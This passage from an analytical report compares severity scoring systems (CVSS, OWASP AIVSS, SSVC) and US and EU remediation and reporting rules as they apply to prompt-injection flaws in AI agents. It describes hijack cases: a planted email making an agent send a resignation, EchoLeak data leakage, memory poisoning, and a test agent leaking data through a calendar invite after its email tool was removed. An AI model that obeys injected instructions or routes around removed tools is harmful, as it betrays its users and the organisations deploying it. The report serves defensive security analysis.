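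FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* replaces scope with separate ratings for vulnerable and subsequent systems. The analyst must still decide where one system ends and the next begins. For the resignation email that OpenAI's browser agent sent, one analyst might treat the browser, the agent and the mail account as a single vulnerable system, because the user connected them and the agent acts through all of them. Another might say that only the agent was vulnerable and that the mail service, which worked as intended, was a subsequent system. OWASP advises analysts to assess subsequent impact by everything the compromised agent can reach through its tools and other agents. That is sensible for an organisation scoring its own installation, but a maker publishing one score for all its customers does not know what each has connected.

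User interaction is similarly hard to score. Its values in CVSS 4.0 are None, Passive (ordinary, unwitting use) and Active (a deliberate step). For the resignation email, an analyst could choose None because the user did nothing with the malicious message, or Passive because the attack could not begin until the user gave the agent a task. Both published scores for EchoLeak are based on no user interaction, even though someone had to ask Copilot a question.

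CVSS also has no field for how often an attack succeeds. An analyst might treat an injection that works one time in ten as a more complex attack, as one that depends on outside conditions, or as no different from one that always works.

A vulnerability's CVSS band can also differ from the vendor's severity rating. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) records another Copilot flaw that leaked information, CVE-2025-53787, with a CVSS score of 7.5, which is in the High band, and a Microsoft severity of Critical. A rule that requires quick action on "critical" vulnerabilities therefore has to specify which rating it uses.

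### AIVSS, step by step

The OWASP AIVSS project released version 0.8, its latest, on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). OWASP reasons that the same flaw does more damage in a system that can plan, use tools and remember. It gives the example of an SQL injection, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool and much worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

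The analyst starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score, since OWASP does not allow version 3.1 scores as input. The analyst then rates ten characteristics of the agent as absent (0), partial (0.5) or full (1) and adds up the ratings. The sum determines how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 the agent's capabilities fill:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because attackers can often reuse a published prompt injection without writing any code. The final equation adds the uplift and allows for protections:

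AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The mitigation factor is 1.00 for absent or weak protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones tested under realistic conditions. The analyst rounds the result to one decimal place.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses a series of prompt injections to gradually change the goal of a long-running online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers without triggering any monitoring. The CVSS score is 2.1 (Low). OWASP rates the ten factors as follows.

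| Factor | What earns a full point | Rating in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | Acts in production without human approval | 0.5 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 0 |
| Language | Natural-language prompts directly drive its actions | 1 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Behaviour varies widely, with weak guardrails | 1 |
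| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | Memory lasts from one session to the next | 1 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles or cross customer boundaries | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Coordinates with other agents in complex ways | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can change its tools or control flow, or run code it generates | 1 |

The ratings add up to 6.5. The uplift is (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, and with no credit for mitigations the score is 2.1 + 4.98 = 7.08. AIVSS rounds this to 7.1, which is High.

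The score in this example depends heavily on a few judgements. OWASP gives self-modification the maximum rating because the assistant updates its own goal during the conversation, which is a generous reading of a criterion about changing tools or running code. With a rating of 0.5, the score would be 6.7, or Medium. The CVSS input is also doubtful. OWASP rates user interaction as "Active" because the attacker must hold a dialogue with the assistant, but the CVSS metric covers only users other than the attacker. A rating of "None" would raise the base score from 2.1 to 6.3 and the AIVSS score to 8.6.

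AIVSS and Microsoft's classification also treat this case very differently. The assistant has no tools and leaks little, so Microsoft would probably give the flaw no severity level.

OWASP's advice on how to use such a score is more convincing than the score itself. If the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, or adding human oversight, because patching the technical flaw would barely lower the overall score. This advice suits instruction confusion well.

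AIVSS may compress the scale too much for setting priorities. OWASP scores ten examples, one for each of its main categories of agent risk. CVSS rates three of them Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. OWASP chose these examples to illustrate serious risks in capable agents, so a real queue of vulnerabilities would probably be more varied. Still, for this set, a team that fixes Critical flaws first would get less help from AIVSS than from CVSS.

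The mitigation factor has the opposite effect. It multiplies the whole score, by 0.67 if the agent has strong mitigations, so a flaw in such an agent cannot score above 6.7 or be rated High, even if its CVSS score is 10. Partial mitigations limit the score to 8.3, which rules out Critical. OWASP calls the 0.67 a provisional value that its contributors agreed on, and it intends to calibrate the value with data from real deployments. Until then, whether an urgent deadline applies may depend mostly on whether an assessor calls the protections strong.

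The score also depends on the AIVSS version. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of an agent payment protocol, used AIVSS 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score with the factor sum. One threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 scored 6.3 (Medium). Under version 0.8, the same inputs would give about 9.3 (Critical).

### Arithmetic on ordinal scales

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so they rank flaws, but the distances between scores have no fixed meaning. For example, the step from 5.0 to 6.0 does not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0. OWASP therefore tells users not to average scores across findings and to treat scores in the same band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equal. It still wants them to act on a difference that crosses a boundary between bands, such as 6.8 against 7.2.

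The AIVSS equation subtracts a CVSS score from 10, multiplies the result and adds the product to the CVSS score, which treats the distances between scores as meaningful. The factor sum likewise treats a move from session memory to permanent memory as adding exactly as much danger as a move from restricted tools to powerful ones. OWASP does not present data for either assumption. AIVSS may still be useful as a checklist, because assessors have to consider autonomy, tools and memory. But the decimal places, and the exact position of a flaw near a boundary, deserve little weight.

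CVSS has a similar weakness, which CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, avoids by leaving out numerical scores. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* uses a decision table to map the six digits of the MacroVector directly to Low, Medium, High or Critical.

### SSVC: a decision instead of a score

SSVC asks a few questions with a handful of possible answers each, and every combination of answers leads to a decision. Three of its fields appear in many public vulnerability records:

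- Exploitation is "none", "public proof of concept" or "active", depending on the evidence that attackers can use the flaw or already do.
- Automatable is "yes" if an attacker can reliably automate the steps up to and including exploitation, which makes attacks on many targets cheap.
- Technical impact is "total" if the attacker gains full control of the affected component or all its information, and otherwise "partial".

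Genevois Informatique's copy of the EchoLeak record shows that the record's SSVC values on the day it became public were no exploitation, automatable, and partial technical impact. To decide how to respond, an organisation must also consider how much it depends on the affected system, so two organisations can correctly reach different decisions about the same flaw. The exploitation value should change as soon as attackers start using a flaw, whereas a CVSS base score stays the same.

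CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, an unfinished draft of an SSVC table for agents, has the same name as OWASP's system. OWASP says its project is working with partners on an SSVC approach and considers the two methods complementary. The CERT/CC draft keeps SSVC's exploitation field and adds two others. The first classifies the agent as a "copilot" under human oversight with no right to run code, a "specialist" with considerable autonomy in one domain, or a "prime mover" that can direct other systems and modify its own logic. The second rates the possible damage to the organisation as contained, significant or critical.

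Each of the draft's 27 combinations leads to one of four outcomes: Defer, Scheduled (at the next regular maintenance), Out-of-Cycle (sooner than that) or Immediate. Eight lead to Immediate and only one to Defer. For a specialist agent whose compromise would disrupt a major business function, the outcome is Scheduled if nobody has shown how to exploit the flaw, Out-of-Cycle once a public demonstration exists, and Immediate once attackers exploit the flaw. For a prime mover that could threaten public safety, the outcome is Immediate even without any sign of exploitation.

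A reader can check such a table row by row, which is harder with an equation. The answers still require judgement. CERT/CC counts a flaw as having a public proof of concept if it has "a well-known method of exploitation". Planting instructions in an email is arguably such a method. If so, "none" would hardly ever be right for prompt injection, no one could ever defer it under the draft, and the "none" in EchoLeak's record was too low.

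Organisations also have to decide for themselves how many days "Immediate" allows and whether mitigation is enough, although a US government directive attaches deadlines to similar variables.

### Do the scores separate one attack from another?

The following studies test whether a severity system distinguishes between attacks, whether it agrees with another system or with expert opinion, or whether different scorers reach the same result. None of them compares the scores that flaws received when they became known with the harm they later caused, which would be the best test.

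*Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, a 2022 draft from NIST, the US standards agency, compared the CVSS equation then in use with the recorded opinions of the experts who maintain it. The equation's scores were on average 0.13 points, and at most 0.40 points, from the nearest set of scores that fully matched those opinions. The equation therefore represented the experts' views fairly accurately, but this does not show whether those views were right about harm. Version 4.0 of CVSS has since replaced the equation.

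*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, December 2024) tested whether established scoring systems can tell attacks on language models apart. It covered 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including prompt injection, two kinds of jailbreak and model theft. Three AI systems, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI, rated every attack under CVSS, SSVC and two older methods, DREAD and OWASP Risk Rating. The researchers averaged the ratings and reviewed the reasoning behind them. They found that the ratings for each factor varied little across the attacks, especially for factors with a fixed set of answers, as in CVSS.

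If nearly every attack receives the same answers, the system cannot help anyone decide which to handle first. The scoring method may have caused some of this uniformity, because averaging three ratings and rounding the result tends to remove extreme values. The researchers checked their method on nine older vulnerabilities with published scores. The averaged ratings matched every CVSS answer for seven of the nine, but all four SSVC answers for only one. The models may have seen the published CVSS scores during training, so agreement with them does not show that the models can score new attacks.

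Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, accept the finding but argue that it comes from scoring attacks in isolation. They model a healthcare assistant and map whole attack paths, from the attacker's first foothold to a goal such as leaking patient records. They rate the exploitability of each step with CVSS and base the impact on the final goal. Two prompt injections with identical ratings can then differ in overall risk, because one first requires the attacker to intercept network traffic and the other requires only a user account. This approach makes sense for agents because the damage depends heavily on what happens after the model follows the injected instructions. However, the study demonstrates the approach on a single modelled system and does not test whether the resulting ranking matches real attacks.

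### Do agent-specific scores rank flaws differently?

*SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) compared CVSS 4.0 with its own score for agent "skills", packages of instructions and tools that users can add to an agent. The Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS) rates five dimensions from 0 to 3: how easily text can redirect the skill, how sensitive its data is, how hard its actions are to undo, how far harm can spread, and how much more dangerous the skill becomes in combination with others. A weighted sum combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 10. The comparison used 78 malicious skills and 22 harmless ones, and a language model supplied both the SARS ratings and the CVSS answers.

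The table shows the average CVSS score for each category, and the SARS score that follows from the category's average ratings.

| Category of skill | Mean CVSS 4.0 | SARS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory poisoning | 4.54 | 6.6 |
| Command injection | 4.16 | 6.3 |
| Privilege abuse | 4.08 | 6.2 |
| Prompt injection | 3.57 | 5.7 |
| Unsafe file operations | 2.62 | 5.2 |
| Supply chain | 2.30 | 5.1 |
| Data exposure | 1.84 | 5.1 |
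| No issue | 0.00 | 1.7 |

Hossain and colleagues emphasise that CVSS rates data exposure and supply chain risks as Low even though both are dangerous in an agent. The two systems do assign different levels, which would matter under a rule that exempts Low flaws from a deadline. But they put the categories in almost exactly the same order, apart from a negligible difference between the two lowest malicious ones. The category results therefore give little reason to think that CVSS ranks agent risks wrongly, though averages can hide larger differences between the systems on individual skills.

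CVSS was sometimes stricter than SARS. On the project's public leaderboard, which covered 1,299 evaluations in May 2026, 164 skills scored High or Critical under CVSS and only 48 did under SARS. CVSS is also harder to apply here than usual, because it is meant for grading flaws in legitimate products and many of these skills were malicious by design.

The results depended heavily on the choice of model. Qwen2.5-32B gave the labelled skills an average SARS score of 5.06 and flagged 95% of them as vulnerable, while Mixtral-8x7B gave them an average of 1.74 and flagged 35%. Switching models could therefore change an organisation's whole list of priorities even if the skills stayed the same.

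### Grading what the agent did

A scorer can avoid some speculation by grading the actions an agent took in a test. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, proposes a scale from L0, no harmful effect, to L6, a chain of increasingly harmful actions. L2 covers reversible actions that affect only the user, and L3 covers irreversible ones. L4, which would include OpenAI's resignation email, means the effect reached someone else, and L5 means the attacker gained access or privileges.

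Owiredu-Ashley applied the scale to 410 test runs of agents that handled email, calendars and files. In one comparison, a defence that removed dangerous tools reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 0%, but scoring the runs by severity showed that one attack had still worked. The agent could no longer send email, so it put the information in a calendar event and invited the attacker's address. The test's own success check missed this because it looked only for an email. With a different defence, the success rate fell from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs at the two highest severity levels rose from one to three. Three runs are too few to show that the defence made attacks worse, but the success rate alone would not have shown the increase.

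Three language models then graded 188 of the runs from plain descriptions, without seeing the grades a fixed program had assigned. They matched the program's grade in 86% to 97% of cases and on average graded slightly too high. All three missed every escalating chain and graded it L4. This agreement shows that different scorers can apply the scale consistently, but not that its levels correspond to harm. For instance, the scale ignores what information is leaked, so an email that leaks a lunch menu and one that leaks the payroll are both L4.

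An attack's category is an even poorer substitute for its severity. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) uses codes from OWASP's top ten agent risks only to make its 451 incident records searchable, and states that the codes are not severity scores.

### Language models as scorers of bug reports

Companies receive so many bounty reports that they have reason to let language models do the first grading. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) tested how well this works. They collected 4,281 public reports from the bounty platforms HackerOne and Huntr, which specialises in AI and machine-learning software. They gave eight models 240 of the Huntr reports, for which the software's maker and the researcher had agreed on a full set of CVSS version 3 answers.

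The best combination of model and prompt gave the right severity level for 49.6% of the reports, compared with 39.2% for always answering "Medium". Further training on other reports raised one small model's accuracy to 56.3%, but this figure is probably too high because the researchers chose the training settings using the same 240 reports.

Most of the errors were overestimates. Every combination overestimated at least 45% of the reports, and the worst overestimated 91%. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low reports. If a company tied deadlines to such scores, minor bugs would compete with serious ones for engineers' time.

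Feng and colleagues examined four reports in detail and identified three causes. The models treated harm that a report said "could" follow as demonstrated. They assumed the worst when information was missing. They also mistook extensive damage for a change of scope, which is the point on which EchoLeak's two scores differ. For example, the CVSS specification describes a Microsoft Word flaw that compromises all of a computer's system files but does not change the scope, yet all eight models classified it as a change of scope.

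Most of the eight models were old by 2026, and the researchers tried Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, on only four reports. It made no arithmetic mistakes, whereas some older models had miscalculated scores from their own answers. A company can prevent such mistakes with any model by having ordinary software calculate the score. Opus 5.5 still exaggerated the severity of one flaw, which let users of a website change their email address without entering a password. It reasoned that an attacker could then take over the account, which the report had not claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. After the researchers reorganised the report to separate demonstrated effects from claimed ones, the score fell to 4.2.

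It is hard to say which of those scores was correct, because the published scores disagree even more. Huntr scored the flaw 8.1, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 3.5. Under a rule based on severity levels, the same bug would be High or Low depending on the source.

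## Deadlines set by governments

On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets how soon US civilian agencies must fix a vulnerability. Each deadline now depends on four facts about the vulnerability and the system that contains it, rather than on a CVSS score. FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for US agencies, has adopted related rules for the companies that sell those services. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has so far set deadlines only for reporting.

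Deadlines for reporting flaws and deadlines for fixing them serve different purposes. A company can report every flaw on time while its agent stays open to attack, or fix a flaw within hours without telling anyone.

### How the US directive sets a deadline

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) covers federal civilian agencies but not national security systems or certain systems of the military and the intelligence agencies. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, it also covers systems that another organisation operates on an agency's behalf, though it binds contractors only through their contracts. The deadline depends on four variables, for which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives definitions:

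- **Asset exposure:** whether unauthenticated or untrusted people can access the system over a public network.
- **KEV status:** whether the vulnerability is in the KEV catalog, CISA's list of flaws that attackers have exploited.
- **Exploit automation:** whether an attacker can reliably automate the attack.
- **Technical impact:** total or partial.

The method is a form of SSVC, which supplies the last two variables, and each combination of answers leads directly to a deadline.

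| System and exploit | Not in KEV, partial impact | Not in KEV, total impact | In KEV, partial impact | In KEV, total impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not exposed, not automatable | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not exposed, automatable | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days and compromise check |
| Exposed, not automatable | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and compromise check |
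| Exposed, automatable | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days and compromise check |

"Next upgrade" means the system's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which could be years away. The three-day deadline applies when at least three of the four answers are the more dangerous ones, as Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026) explains. The longer deadlines do not depend only on the number of dangerous answers. For example, a flaw in the KEV catalog has to be fixed within 14 days even if the other three answers are the less dangerous ones. An automatable flaw that gives total control of an unexposed system can wait 60 days if it is not in the catalog.

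Some published summaries give the wrong deadline for some combinations of answers. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) gives three days and a compromise check for every KEV flaw with total impact, but the deadline is 14 days if the system is not exposed and the attack cannot be automated. Automox, which sells patching software, writes that a flaw with the worst answer to all four questions gets a slower deadline once its system is no longer exposed, but the deadline stays at three days. Taking such a system off the internet would reduce the risk but would not give the agency more time under the directive.

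The deadlines are in calendar days. Automox explains that the period starts when CISA adds the flaw to the catalog or when an agency finds it on one of its systems, whichever comes first. An agency that cannot show that a system is unexposed must treat it as exposed. The deadline can also change with the circumstances. For example, an agency that had 60 days may have 14 after CISA lists the flaw.

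### The check for compromise

A patch generally does not remove an attacker who is already inside a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. In the most serious cases, agencies must therefore also quickly investigate whether someone has broken in, a step called "forensic triage".

Inside Privacy summarises CISA's recommended schedule, which starts when the flaw enters the catalog. Within two hours, an agency should determine whether the check applies and call in its response team. Within a day, it should save evidence that would disappear when a computer is switched off, then install the critical patches and begin containing the affected systems. Saving the evidence first matters because a hasty repair can destroy it. The agency should then look for signs of unauthorised access and produce a report by the end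 of the third day.

The same reasoning applies to agents. If a planted email has made an agent save a malicious instruction in its memory, closing the route the email took does not delete that instruction or remove a mail-forwarding rule the agent created on the attacker's instructions. However, the directive requires the check only when the technical impact is total. CISA recorded the impact of EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, as partial, so the directive would not require a check for a similar flaw even after attackers had used it.

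### What the directive replaced

The directive revoked two earlier ones. BOD 19-02, from 2019, gave agencies 15 days to fix critical vulnerabilities on systems reachable from the internet. BOD 22-01 created the KEV catalog in 2021 and, according to Tenable, normally gave agencies two weeks to fix a newer flaw in the catalog and six months for an older one. It treated an exploited flaw on a public website the same as that flaw on an isolated machine, and it did not let agencies defer fixes.

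The directive makes short deadlines more predictable, but CISA could already shorten the deadline for an individual flaw. Tod Beardsley, who used to head the KEV section at CISA, wrote that it had always been "a little mysterious" when a flaw received an unusual deadline such as one day or seven. CISA continued to set such deadlines after June. On Tuesday 27 October 2026, DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported a two-day deadline for flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

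Agencies had to start updating their policies immediately and had 60 days to revise their processes. They must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026. CISA will reassess the periods every fiscal year.

### Doubts about feasibility

CISA tested the table on the vulnerabilities of one large, unnamed civilian agency. About 1% would have needed a fix within three days, and more than 60% could have waited for the next upgrade. According to Federal News Network, Chris Butera, CISA's acting executive assistant director for cybersecurity, said that agencies should be able to meet the three-day deadline and that CISA had deliberately not set a 24-hour one.

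This is encouraging but thin evidence, because one agency may not resemble the hundred or so others. Even a small percentage can mean a lot of work, since 1% of 200,000 open vulnerabilities would be 2,000 urgent fixes. Beardsley doubted that so many agencies could meet three-day deadlines and expected such deadlines to be frequent, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Butera and Beardsley may both be right about the numbers, since urgent cases can be a small share of the total and still arrive every week. CISA cited a median of 43 days for organisations to resolve vulnerabilities fully, so three days would be a large change.

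Missing data may cause further delays. CISA states that it publishes KEV status, exploit automation and technical impact for every CVE identifier, which would leave agencies to determine only exposure. But Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, found such ratings for only 45.8% of CVEs. Garrity's company, VulnCheck, sells ratings that would fill the gap, so it has an interest in reporting one, but anyone can check the figure against CISA's public data. If an agency has to rate a vulnerability itself and the three-day deadline applies, the rating may take up part of those three days.

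The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also notes that CISA's guidance does not address vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or vulnerabilities that have no patch. Installing the available patch is the default way to comply, and an agency that has severe difficulty doing so should contact CISA. This is workable for ordinary software, where the lack of a patch is usually temporary. But instruction confusion has no patch, so an agency could have to ask for an exception with no end date.

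### How well the four questions fit agents

Exposure is the hardest of the four to judge for an agent. Suppose an agency runs an email assistant on a private network. No outsider can connect to it, but it reads messages from anyone who knows an employee's email address. Whether untrusted people can "access" the assistant depends on whether sending it text counts as access. Tenable describes exposure as being reachable from outside through a routable IP address, so under that description the assistant is not exposed.

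For a flaw with EchoLeak's ratings (automatable, with partial impact), the agency would have 14 days to fix the assistant if it counted as exposed and 60 days if it did not. Once CISA had listed the flaw as exploited, the deadlines would be 3 days and 14 days. The narrower reading of exposure gives the longer deadline in both cases, even though an attacker needs only to send an email. An agency following the rule that doubtful systems count as exposed would use the shorter deadline, but it might not consider the assistant doubtful if network scans showed that outsiders could not connect to it.

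Under CERT/CC's definition, an exploit has partial impact if it gives the attacker only a low chance of total control. An emailed injection that let an attacker take over a computer once in fifty attempts might therefore be rated partial, even though the attacker could send the email a thousand times. That rating would lengthen the deadline from 3 days to 14 if the system is exposed, the attack can be automated, and the vulnerability is not yet in the KEV catalog.

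CISA also focused the directive on the edge of the network and acknowledges that flaws deeper inside are less urgent under it. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026) quotes CISA's reasoning that attackers inside a network mostly rely on valid credentials and exploitable configurations, which agencies should address by other means, such as tighter configurations and dividing up the network. A hijacked agent behaves much like such an attacker, because it uses its own valid login to do things its permissions allow. CISA's preferred defences would help, but the directive sets no deadline for agencies to narrow an agent's permissions.

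The largest gap is that a flaw without a CVE identifier cannot be in the KEV catalog, however many victims it has. Under the 2021 directive, CISA also listed a flaw only if it had a clear remedy, such as an update from the maker. A single injection route in a named product can meet both conditions, but the underlying weakness in the model that makes injection possible meets neither.

### FedRAMP's rules for cloud services

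The rules in FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) cover weaknesses that a provider finds in any way, including through bug bounties, testing and incidents. The document notes that earlier guidance generally dealt only with CVE-type flaws. Under the new rules, even an outdated description of a security control counts as a vulnerability.

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) counts a vulnerability as internet-reachable if a payload from the internet can trigger it, even if the vulnerable component has no internet connection itself. It gives the example of SQL injection, in which a website passes a visitor's malicious text to a database on a private network. An email assistant that processes a stranger's message is reachable in the same way. Providers must also assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they cannot, so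 uncertainty about automation cannot delay a fix.

The provider then rates the likely impact on government customers from N0 (practically no harm) to N5 (a debilitating effect on more than one agency). The time allowed also depends on the service's certification class. Mondaq's *Leveling Up* describes Class A as the pilot level and Classes B, C and D as low, moderate and high. The table shows the time allowed for vulnerabilities that are both internet-reachable and likely to be exploitable.

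| Impact rating | Classes A and B | Class C | Class D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N5 | 4 days | 2 days | 12 hours |
| N4 | 8 days | 4 days | 2 days |
| N3 | 32 days | 16 days | 8 days |
| N2 | 96 days | 48 days | 24 days |

The periods are longer, up to 192 days, if the vulnerability cannot be reached from the internet or is probably not exploitable. They start when the provider finishes its evaluation, which should take at most 14 days from detection in Class A, 7 in Class B, 5 in Class C and 2 in Class D. A Class C provider could therefore respond to an N5 flaw a week after detecting it and still meet the deadline.

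### Credit for mitigation

A FedRAMP provider can meet these periods without removing the vulnerability if it lowers the impact rating, even through partial mitigation. Under FedRAMP's definition, a fully mitigated vulnerability is still present but poses negligible risk. If the provider can neither fully mitigate nor remediate the vulnerability, it should keep reducing the risk in steps.

This suits prompt injection much better than a patch deadline does. Stopping an email assistant from sending messages outside the organisation might reduce a flaw from N4 to N2 in an afternoon. The provider would have addressed the most harmful consequence by the deadline and could then work on better protection.

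FedRAMP's rules on filters are too lenient for prompt injection. FedRAMP stops counting a vulnerability as internet-reachable once the provider intercepts, sanitises or deflects the payloads that trigger it. Such filtering is reliable against SQL injection, but not against a prompt injection that an attacker can reword. A provider that blocked one reported wording and moved the flaw to the slower schedule would be misapplying the rule, because other triggering messages would still get through. But the rules don't specify how much a filter has to stop, so two providers could reasonably disagree about whether the same filter is enough.

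If a provider has not fully mitigated or remediated a vulnerability within 192 days of evaluating it, or does not expect to, it must classify the vulnerability as "accepted" and explain why to its agency customers. Read literally, this rule would cover instruction confusion in almost every agent that handles outside text, unless the agent's permissions made the risk negligible. That would be useful to agencies because they would have a written statement of which attacks remain possible and could restrict what they connected to the agent. FedRAMP recommends that agencies review accepted vulnerabilities rated above N2, which also gives providers a reason to rate them at N2 or below.

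Providers should remediate known exploited vulnerabilities by CISA's due dates even if they have already fully mitigated them. A FedRAMP (2026) notice published a week before the final rules had suggested that providers would not need to fully remediate a flaw once they had mitigated it enough that attackers could no longer reach it from the internet or automate the attack. The final wording seems to limit this option to flaws outside the KEV catalog, although the notice also allows exceptions to the KEV dates for valid technical reasons.

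It is not entirely clear how binding the periods are. Providers "must" evaluate and report on vulnerabilities, but they "should" respond within the periods in the table, which leaves room for justified exceptions. However, the notice calls the periods maximums and is backed by a serious penalty. Both sets of rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026. A provider that does not yet follow them can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, and FedRAMP will inform all agencies of the plan. After that date, FedRAMP will revoke the certification. FedRAMP had planned to make the rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028, but chose earlier dates because of CISA's directive.

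Providers must send a readable report on their vulnerabilities at least monthly. Class C and D providers should also treat an internet-reachable, likely exploitable flaw rated N4 or N5 as a reportable incident until they have reduced it to N3, even if no attack has occurred. In April 2026, FedRAMP proposed that Class D providers report incidents within 15 minutes to one hour, and Class C providers within one hour to one business day, according to Mondaq.

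### The European reporting clock

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of "products with digital elements", which include software, and not to the organisations that use them. Since 11 September 2026, a maker must report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out the stages:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation;
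- a full notification within 72 hours of becoming aware;
- a final report no later than 14 days after a corrective measure is available.

The maker reports through a single platform to the national response team in the country of its main establishment. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, normally receives the report at the same time. The national team then passes the report on to its counterparts wherever the product is sold, but may delay doing so in exceptional circumstances for justified security reasons. Reporting for severe incidents that affect a product's security has the same two early stages, but the final report is due within a month.

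The 14 days for sending the final report begin only when a measure exists, so a maker that takes a year to develop one can still report on time. The regulation refers to a "corrective or mitigating measure", so in a case of prompt injection, a new restriction on an agent's tools could start the 14 days even though injected instructions can still confuse the model.

A vulnerability can be reportable without a CVE identifier. Under the regulation, a vulnerability is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration would not qualify. OpenAI therefore would not have had to report the resignation email attack, which its own automated attacker found, but it would have to report the same method if criminals used it against Atlas users. The maker must also tell affected users about the vulnerability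 and, where necessary, how they can limit the harm.

The duty to fix vulnerabilities starts later, on 11 December 2027. Makers must then address and remediate them "without delay", in proportion to the risk, though the Act gives no number of days. They must also provide free security updates during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Where their risk assessment shows that the requirement applies, makers must put products on the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Read strictly, this would be hard to meet for any agent that reads strangers' email. But the Act calls a vulnerability exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively in practical conditions, so a maker would probably argue that it had limited the agent's permissions enough to make attacks impractical.

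Breaching these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act exempts small and micro enterprises from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. The article on penalties applies only from December 2027, so the reporting duty carries no fines under the Act for its first fifteen months.

### Installed agents and remote services

Whether the Act covers an agent depends largely on whether the maker supplies software that runs on the customer's side. A coding agent or browser that a user installs is a product with digital elements. The Act also treats remote processing as part of that product if the maker designed or is responsible for it and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. Atlas is an installed browser that depends on a model on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI would also have to report an exploited flaw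 in the server-side part.

An agent that people use only through an ordinary website is probably outside the Act, because it has no installed product for the remote service to support. Such services can fall under NIS2, an EU directive on the security of important organisations, including cloud providers. NIS2 sets similar deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and one month, but for reporting significant incidents, not vulnerabilities as such.

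Two products with the same risk can have different reporting duties. A planted email could exploit the same model through an installed mail program or through a website, but the maker would have to report the vulnerability only in the installed program. A maker that offers both versions would in practice have to report once attackers had exploited the flaw in the installed one.

If a small company builds a desktop agent on another company's model, the small company is the product's maker and has to report, even if the vulnerability is in the model and the small company cannot find out why the attack worked.

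### Laws written for AI

AI-specific laws also set reporting deadlines, but these are meant for much larger harms. The table gives the thresholds for developers of the most capable models.

| Law | Which models or developers | Period for reporting | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
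| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of models above 10^26 operations | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 covers deaths or injuries caused by stolen or altered model weights or by loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's law covers broadly similar events. A planted email that makes an agent leak a company's contracts falls far below these thresholds, although an injection that let someone sabotage a power grid could reach them.

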